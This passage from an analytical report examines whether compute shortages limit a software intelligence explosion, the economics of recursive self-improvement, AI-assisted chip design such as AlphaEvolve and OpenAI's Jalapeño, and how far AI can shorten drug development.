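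The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would indicate complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but the first uses better data.

Much depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is below 1 and compute is fixed, Whitfill and Wu calculate that explosive progress is possible only if algorithmic improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

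### The reply to the bottleneck argument

Earlier versions of the argument took σ from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, gives several reasons why AI research may differ from manufacturing.

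The factory estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. AI could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Factory data also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

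Forethought also argues that experimental compute isn't really fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency gains don't make these more numerous because companies use the gains to train more capable models. But the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years, while algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ as low as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If researchers and frontier experiments were almost perfect complements, progress would have slowed however many researchers the companies hired.

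The final argument concerns the ceiling on the speed-up, which is 2^(−1/ρ) when α is 0.5. That is about 6 at ρ = −0.4, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited research labour could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. It thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This range is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

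If Forethought's range for ρ is right, the bottleneck matters little at first but a great deal later. A hundredfold increase in research labour makes research 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. A millionfold increase makes it 24 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 1,000 times as fast at ρ = 0. Forethought put the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year, without new hardware. ρ also matters for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation that holds experimental compute constant while research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software.

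### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Much of this dispute depends on whether a test on a small model predicts the result on a large one. If results from models trained with a thousandth of the frontier's compute reliably held at full size, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized run.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a University of Chicago team sorted past improvements in language models by whether they help at small scale. The team tested some of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, about a ninth of the original's size, and measured how much more compute the model would have needed to do as well without them. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave the same benefit as about 3.5 times as much compute. The largest advance, the transformer architecture behind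 today's language models, gave the same benefit as 10 to 50 times as much compute, but only in large models.

Small tests can mislead, as they did with multi-query attention, a technique introduced in 2019 that reduces the memory a model needs while it processes text. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, which already had enough memory, so it seemed to offer little. It became important later, when larger models ran short of memory.

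The team's conclusion rests on few cases, since nearly all the advances that needed scale were the transformer or derived from it. The team took its figures for gains at large scale from earlier publications because it couldn't afford to test large models itself. It measured only how well the models predicted text and left out reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the industry's research effort.

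Josephson also accepts that researchers don't need constant frontier-sized runs, because experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify the promising ideas. Such experiments are small only by the standards of the largest companies. By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. If half of them went to experiments that each used 500 chips, about 870 experiments could run at once. A company with a hundredth of that compute could run eight or nine.

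Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict how well a larger model will do, offer another way round the problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and might learn to do it better, but they want more data before deciding whether experiments must grow as frontier models do. On the evidence so far, σ is probably below 1 but not close to zero. Small and medium-sized experiments have been good enough for steady progress, but some of the most valuable ideas needed large ones.

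### Parallel work and the time each round takes

Self-improvement may be slow even with enough compute and labour, because some research has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

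AI research has similar limits. Many of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes technical advances, such as faster chips. A million agents also need to avoid duplicating work and to combine their findings. Agents can share code and records more easily than people can, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain, after which coordination methods would have to improve to keep up with the number of agents.

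If those methods improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual calculations hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress explodes later than those calculations imply. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work.

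The length of each round of self-improvement matters too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time. In many economic models, capabilities go to infinity by a particular date once progress accelerates strongly enough. Ord shows that this requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a round always takes at least a month, for example, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount. Progress could still be extremely fast, because each round could bring a larger gain than the one before.

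Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Companies can shorten each round of self-improvement by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but it isn't clear by how much. A company slowed mainly by waiting for training runs to finish would gain little from giving more chips to research, and might do better to sell that computing capacity to customers.

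### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply the strengths of the links in the loop:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

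They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used in its study of Anthropic. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the gain from better algorithms at 6.5 index points, which is how much models have gained with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assume that a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add as much. The product is then above 1 if each additional index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

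The actual figure has been about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain at about fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or just under 9% per point. By this estimate, the self-improvement loop speeds up research but can't yet sustain its own acceleration.

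The 9% is probably too high as an average, since the staff probably overestimated the gain and labour is only one input to research. If the true gain was twofold, the average is about 4%. But the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. If almost all of a fourfold gain came with the last six points, those points would have added 23% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

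The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three, as one of the listed estimates suggests, the return to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold would be higher if research inputs have grown faster than threefold. They may well have, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

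METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is consistent with this result. A self-improvement loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress, particularly when the company also adds chips and staff every year. The acceleration would fade if the company stopped adding them.

If a company divides its research budget efficiently, one more index point raises research effort by γ × S, where S is the share of R&D spending that goes to compute for running agents and γ is how much a more capable agent is worth compared with a larger number of agents. Older measurements of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its R&D budget on running agents if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Outsiders have almost no data on this share, but if OpenAI's could grow 100-fold, it must have started below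 1% of research compute.

Spending more on agents also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of around $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. The evidence on the agents comes from a single run.

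The test also assumes that better algorithms are as good as more training compute, which may be wrong when chips are short. Measurements suggest that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs, a company with fixed training compute could make discoveries it can't use. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were planning larger runs. In a lasting shortage, researchers would have more reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do.

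### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research need not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into self-improvement. Models could become very good at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to judge or that depends on scarce data.

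Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. Amdahl's law also applies to training, so if agents can improve only one of two processes that each use half the compute, total efficiency can at most double. Some parts of the software also have natural limits, since code that already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity can at best become twice as fast.

A company might therefore see a rapid acceleration that ends after a few months, when agents have improved everything they are good at improving. Progress on a narrow task could also help with other tasks, for instance if agents working on a benchmark discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

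### Compute for running AI researchers

Most of this debate is about chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies the chips that run the AIs doing the research. In its model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

As AI learns to do more tasks, a company has to spread the same chips over more work. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run agents that do the work of 3,000 more. Once AI can do 75% of the tasks, automated tasks and human tasks get the same amount of research labour per task. If AI then learns more tasks, there aren't enough agents to cover them, so people have to help with some of the tasks AI can do, and output stays at the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. Output then rises only if each agent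 needs less compute or the company gets more chips.

Improving efficiency alone isn't enough either, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit progress. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough, and Tadepalli calculates a return for each that must be above 1. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

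Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on rough data and on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a company could meet both conditions and still be unable to test its agents' ideas. But progress could go further than the model allows if AI chose research directions better than any person can. Either way, the result gives companies that are short of chips a strong reason to use agents to reduce the compute needed to run agents.

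### What the next chip is worth

The same formula gives the value of another chip in research. In the earlier example, research labour rose tenfold while experimental compute stayed fixed. Suppose the company can now increase either research labour or experimental compute by 10%.

| σ | Research output so far | Gain from 10% more experimental compute | Gain from 10% more research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
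| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 7% | 3% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2% | 8% |

If compute limits the self-improvement loop, research speeds up less, but each additional chip matters more. The company then has good reason to move chips from customers to experiments, and less reason to start more agents. If labour can easily replace experiments, the loop runs faster and the company can leave its experimental compute mostly unchanged. A cap on research compute would also slow progress more when compute is the limit.

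The company still has to weigh these gains against what customers would pay for the compute, and it has to put the chips toward whatever is holding up research. Another thousand chips for experiments do little if there are too few agents to use them, or if everyone is waiting for a three-month training run to finish.

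## Chip design and chip production

A company short of chips can also use AI to ease the shortage. Agents can tune the code that runs on today's chips, which takes days to weeks. They can help design a better chip, which takes a year or more to reach production, or help the industry build factories, which takes several years.

### Gains now and gains later

If a company has 1 million chips and an agent finds a way to do the same work with 1% less compute, the company frees 10,000 chips as soon as it installs the new code. A new chip that is twice as good but ships in two years frees none until then. By that time, the 1% saving will have supplied 240,000 chip-months.

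Once it arrives, the better chip overtakes the tuned code in total benefit after about five and a half months, if the company installs 20,000 a month in place of the old model. Each new chip adds the equivalent of one extra old chip, so the total benefit after t months is about 10,000 × t² chip-months, compared with 10,000 × (24 + t) from the tuned code. A patient company would therefore prefer the new chip, but one that is turning customers away this quarter may not be able to wait. Compute may also be less scarce by the time the chip arrives, as the falling price of multi-year rental contracts suggests.

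In a large fleet, tuning almost immediately saves as much compute as it used. If the search for that 1% used 100 chips for a week, or 16,800 chip-hours, the 10,000 freed chips would make up for it in less than two hours. A company with only 1,000 chips would free ten of them and need 70 days to recover the same compute. The companies with the most chips therefore have the strongest reason to use agents this way.

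### Tuning the code on today's chips

The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an agent that improves programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Two Gemini models then propose changes, a fast one to cover more ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ones. The system runs and scores each new version, then stores it in a database that it uses to write the next prompt.

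One of its discoveries was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity goes to waste. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year. That figure covers all of Google's computing, so we can't tell how many AI chips the rule freed.

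AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code. This made the kernel, the small program that does the multiplication, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. Tuning such a kernel used to take experts weeks. AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments, so engineers can now tune code they would not have had time for.

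Google's engineers had already optimised this code heavily, and less optimised software has more room for improvement. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's announcement (2025). Faster code lets customers do the same work with fewer chips, though many will probably use the freed capacity to do more work.

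AI-written code also makes it easier to switch to a different kind of chip. Kernels written for one chip run badly or not at all on another, which has kept many companies with Nvidia. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's agents helped get three models it had not planned for running well on Jalapeño, its own new chip, within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These results are compatible with the 25% success rate of OpenAI's agents on code for serving models, because an agent can fail often and still end up with a fast kernel when a computer can check and time each attempt.

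A fleet would still need about 70 separate gains of 1% to double its output.

### The dispute over chip layout

Google was using AI to design chips well before AlphaEvolve. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a system, later named AlphaChip, that uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks one at a time on an empty grid. Its score rewards short wires and penalises crowding. The team reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

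Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and published a critical assessment in 2023. They found that it generally did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. Google's team replied in 2024 that the critics had not pre-trained the system on earlier chips, had given it far less computing power and had tested it on outdated manufacturing processes. *Nature* investigated and kept the article, with an addendum.

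Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU, so they were good enough to manufacture. But this doesn't settle whether an older method would have done as well with the same computing power. Outsiders can't run that comparison on the TPU designs because Google keeps them secret.

### Designing the next chip

Newer systems also work on the circuits themselves. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for a TPU to remove unnecessary bits, and the new version had to pass checks that its answers were still correct. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast local memory, a task that had taken people months.

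AI helped shrink the matrix engine in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10%, and another set of arithmetic units by 8% (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). The whole chip shrinks by less because it also contains other circuits, but OpenAI could use the space for more computing power. OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) that it was using the same approach on AMD's hardware. It also tested whether its models could design a processor core from a written specification.

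Nvidia reported in 2022 that its H100 contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* describes a benchmark that Nvidia released in October 2026 with ChipAgents, a start-up that helps customers automate chip design. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%. The low score is compatible with the successes at Google and OpenAI, where engineers chose problems that suited the AI and kept only the results that worked. An agent that has to handle any problem that comes up in a chip project needs a much wider range of skills.

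Companies that sell chip-design software are adding agents too. Synopsys, one of the largest, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Synopsys and OpenAI are also building a model that operates Synopsys's design tools itself, according to Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

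Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, sorts the start-ups into those that sell design agents, those that build training tasks for AI developers to teach their models chip design, and those that use AI to design their own chips. Ricursive, founded by the AlphaChip team, is in the last group and is valued at $4 billion. All three groups have trouble getting data because chip companies keep most real designs private.

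The start-up Architect Labs has its own processor design, called Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions in sequence. The lead fell to 3.83 times on 15 workloads without AI tuning. Nobody has manufactured the tested design yet, and processors faster than an in-order core are common. Frostbite is also a general-purpose processor, so it would not directly relieve a shortage of AI chips.

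### From a finished design to a working data centre

The Jalapeño chip is the best case for judging how much time AI saves. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. A design cycle usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu. But the whole project took longer than nine months. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the nine months began with the first circuit code, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring.

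| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins to hire the design team |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start writing the circuit code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Testing of the first chips begins |
| August 2026 | The factory is making a revised version that does about 25% more work per watt |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to begin using a small number of systems |
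| End of 2027 | The factory is due to deliver most of the planned output |

OpenAI's chip project takes about 42 months from the first hiring to the bulk of the output. If AI halved the nine months between circuit code and tape-out, the total would fall by only about 11%. OpenAI credits the speed so far to its models, Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, so it is unclear how much came from AI.

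After tape-out, agents have less to speed up. The factory has to finish each layer of circuits before it starts the next, and OpenAI waited about six months before it could test real chips. If testing reveals a mistake in the circuits, the factory may have to make the chip again, which adds months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that OpenAI must also validate the chip, raise the share of chips that work and fit them into complete systems. Experienced chip designers have to wait too. Nvidia's Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, and the first systems were only starting to reach customers about ten months later.

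AI can still catch problems before manufacturing starts. Software can prove that a rewritten arithmetic circuit gives the same output as the original for every possible input, so an agent can try many rewrites safely. Performance is harder to predict. An OpenAI simulator comes within 5% of measured hardware performance, which is accurate enough to reject a bad idea but perhaps not to confirm a 3% improvement. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks.

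The finished chip should still help considerably. On three public models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, based on each chip's rated power. SemiAnalysis saw the tests run in OpenAI's laboratory, but the tests used short requests rather than long agent sessions, which are more demanding. Shan and colleagues think Rubin is the fairer comparison, and Jalapeño produces almost the same output per dollar as Rubin.

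Work per watt matters because power currently limits OpenAI more than money does. The Jalapeño programme's next goal is 100 megawatts of chips. At the measured ratios, these would do as much work as 150 to 190 megawatts of the older Nvidia systems. The gain is equivalent to 50 to 90 megawatts of those older systems, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can't train new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. But it can run research agents, and it frees Nvidia chips that can train new models. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was also working on its own chip.

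### More chips from factories

A new chip design doesn't increase the supply of the scarcest parts. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip uses high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, as Nvidia's chips do, so when OpenAI buys them, other buyers may get less. A better chip adds to the world's compute only to the extent that it does more with each unit of memory, packaging and power.

Factories can sometimes produce more working chips without expanding. If 80% of the chips on a wafer work and better process control raises that to 84%, output rises by 5%. AI can help with the calculations behind such improvements. The light that prints circuits blurs at very small sizes, so engineers compute distorted patterns that print correctly on the silicon. Substrate, an American start-up developing chip-making machines, used AlphaEvolve to make its software for these calculations several times faster. Google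 DeepMind reports that the benefit is larger simulations, and much more work would be needed to turn those into more chips.

A new chip factory takes years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Agents can help with plans, permit applications and schedules, but people still have to put up the building, install the machines and learn to run them together. Until robots can do much of this work, AI will probably shorten the process by months rather than years.

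### Three kinds of feedback

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and code behind AI. In the chip-technology loop, it makes chips do more computation, and in the chip-production loop, it helps make more chips. Tuning kernels belongs to the software loop because it doesn't change the hardware.

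They argue that each loop could produce accelerating progress by itself. The hardware loops would start more slowly but could continue after software improvements ran out. They estimate that the three loops together could raise effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Because this estimate is about what physics allows, it is of little use to a company deciding how to allocate its chips next year.

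A shortage of compute favours the software loop first. A company can use a software gain at once, on chips it already has, and keep the whole benefit if rivals don't find the same improvement. With a gain in chip technology, it has to wait for a factory to make the new chips and share the proceeds with firms such as Broadcom and TSMC. The chip-production loop would do most to end a lasting shortage, but AI companies don't own the factories. Memory makers and TSMC decide whether to expand, and they lose money if demand has fallen by the time a new factory opens.

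Still, chip design can go ahead while compute is scarce because it needs little of it. If 1,000 chip engineers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, estimated earlier at $210,000 of compute a year, they would need about $210 million of compute a year. That is less than 3% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025. Much of the simulation and checking runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. People may be harder to find than compute, since Huxiu reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire engineers who know the advanced design tools. OpenAI is already well into developing the second generation of its chip and has begun planning a third.

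The loops also differ in who gains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop to concentrate power in one company or country, because a single developer can run it with its own chips and staff. If progress also depends on chip production, the benefits and bargaining power spread to the many countries and industries that supply the factories. A shortage favours software, so it helps the companies that already have the most compute, until they need better chips to go further.

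## Biology and medicine

Most of the time spent developing a new drug goes to work outside the computer. Biologists have plenty of work for frontier models, but before a treatment reaches patients, cells have to grow, animals and volunteers have to take the drug, and regulators have to study the results. The value of more compute in biology depends on how much it can shorten these steps.

### General and specialised models

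Much of a biologist's work consists of reading, planning and programming, which general models do well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a frontier model adapted to review literature, suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences, and its best of ten attempts at predicting what a sequence does ranked above 95% of human experts. Ten attempts need roughly ten times as much inference as one, and a scientist who doesn't know the answer can't simply pick the best attempt. A model can also choose which experiments the robots in an automated laboratory run next, but this doesn't make the cells grow faster.

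Specialised biological models learn from protein sequences, genomes or molecular structures rather than mostly from ordinary text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, found that specialised models consistently beat general ones such as GPT-4 on specific prediction tasks. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer general models still use specialised ones as tools.

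Specialised models also need far less compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models and found that the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs. Those runs took around 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.1 million H100-hours at 25% utilisation. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to a million or more H100s, could supply that in about an hour.

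Epoch AI thinks biological AI models are limited more by a lack of good data than by compute. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that larger protein models don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better, and suggests that new kinds of data may help more than scale alone. Latent Space's *ESM* presents a more optimistic view of compute. It features Alex Rives, who works at Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's research organisation, Biohub. His protein models learned structure and function from sequences alone and improved predictably with more compute. Both views could be right, since predicting a protein's structure is a different task from predicting what a mutation does to it.

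Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) shows how a general-purpose model can work with specialised ones. Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, as many medicines do. It chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised models to generate shapes and sequences, improved the candidates over several rounds and selected the most promising. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 23% to 35% of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. It failed on maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface is hard to attach to.

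More compute seems to have saved some laboratory work. When Claude Mythos Preview designed for all targets in one session, it had up to about 960 H100-hours per target, and 27% of its designs worked. When it had a separate session and up to 2,500 H100-hours for each target, 35% worked. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about 285 designs instead of 375 to find 100 that work. Some of the improvement may have come from concentrating on one target at a time, and the two sets of targets differed slightly.

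Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) prices a 2,500 H100-hour session at about $10,000, which is cheap for an AI company. Anthropic's fleet could run fifteen such sessions in just over two minutes, not counting the tokens Claude used, which Anthropic did not limit. Another Anthropic model later sped up more than 30 specialised biology models about fourfold on average, so a session might now need about 600 H100-hours, though the laboratory tests still take weeks.

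### From idea to approved drug

Drug development usually begins with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether the drug is safe in people, Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials test it in many more patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug.

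The first two durations below come from The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, and the rest from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

| Stage | Approximate years | Years if discovery takes half as long | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6 | 3 | Analysis, design and laboratory tests |
| Preclinical | 2.5 | 2.5 | Cells and animals |
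| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Volunteers and safety checks |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Patients' response to the drug |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Recruiting and following many patients |
| Review | 1.3 | 1.3 | The regulator |
| Total | 19 | 16 | |

Halving the discovery stage shortens the whole process by only 16%, and even instant discovery would leave 13 years. Other estimates of the total are lower. OpenAI's is 10 to 15 years. The Scientist puts all three phases of trials at only four to seven years, and the midpoints of its ranges for the whole process add up to just under 15 years, in which case halving discovery saves 20%.

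According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to find a new target for a lung disease and optimise a molecule against it, compared with the usual four to five years. The drug still had to go through human trials, which began in 2021.

Trials have not become faster. The median time from a drug's first human trial to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) to 10 years in 2025 (IQVIA, *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). Recruitment is part of the reason. The median time to enrol a trial's patients is more than 16 months, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026).

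Dario Amodei has speculated that trials could take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but the trial would still take about as long. In osteoporosis, her example, tests in rats predict the human response so well that about 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But researchers have to wait for enough fractures to compare the groups, so they follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage development.

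Her argument is weaker for drugs with very large effects. If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect the benefit, and researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But patients still need time to respond, and rare side effects appear only when many people have taken the drug.

AI might help more by reducing failures. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, predicts new models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight. He also thinks better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. A company would then need about six candidates per approved drug instead of twelve or thirteen.

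The evidence so far supports only part of this. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites an analysis of only around sixty AI-discovered molecules. In that analysis, 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, well above the historical average, but about 40% passed Phase 2, which is close to the historical average. IQVIA (2026) found a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies. AI seems to produce safer molecules, but it hasn't yet become much better at identifying which targets matter in a disease. Teslo argues that improving this will take much more human data, which comes from trials.

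More inference can also speed up the paperwork. Udinmwen (2026) reports one such gain in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If a document review took a month, an 89% cut would save about 27 days in a ten-year programme. Larger savings would need regulators to accept earlier measurements, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo reports that qualifying bone density for this use took 12 years, mainly because the trial data were scattered, funding was weak and the approval process was slow.

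The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) argues that regulators should ask what uncertainty each trial would resolve. A near copy of an approved biological drug may not need another trial to show that it works, but a drug for an untested Alzheimer's mechanism does. If AI multiplies the number of promising molecules, the FDA will have more to review.

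### How much compute biology receives

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, both open to biology and other sciences. Before this expansion, the credits had mostly supported work in the biological sciences. Anthropic is also backing a protein design competition with up to $1 million in credits. OpenAI's median researcher would use $50,000 worth of AI in about 21 working days. The competition's $1 million is about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

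Grants account for only part of biology's use of frontier AI. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reports that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic has also set up a biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

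OpenAI works with drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna, but it announced GPT-Rosalind without disclosing an amount of compute. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to find drugs, raised $600 million in 2025. That sum also pays for staff and laboratory work, so it can't be converted into chip-hours.

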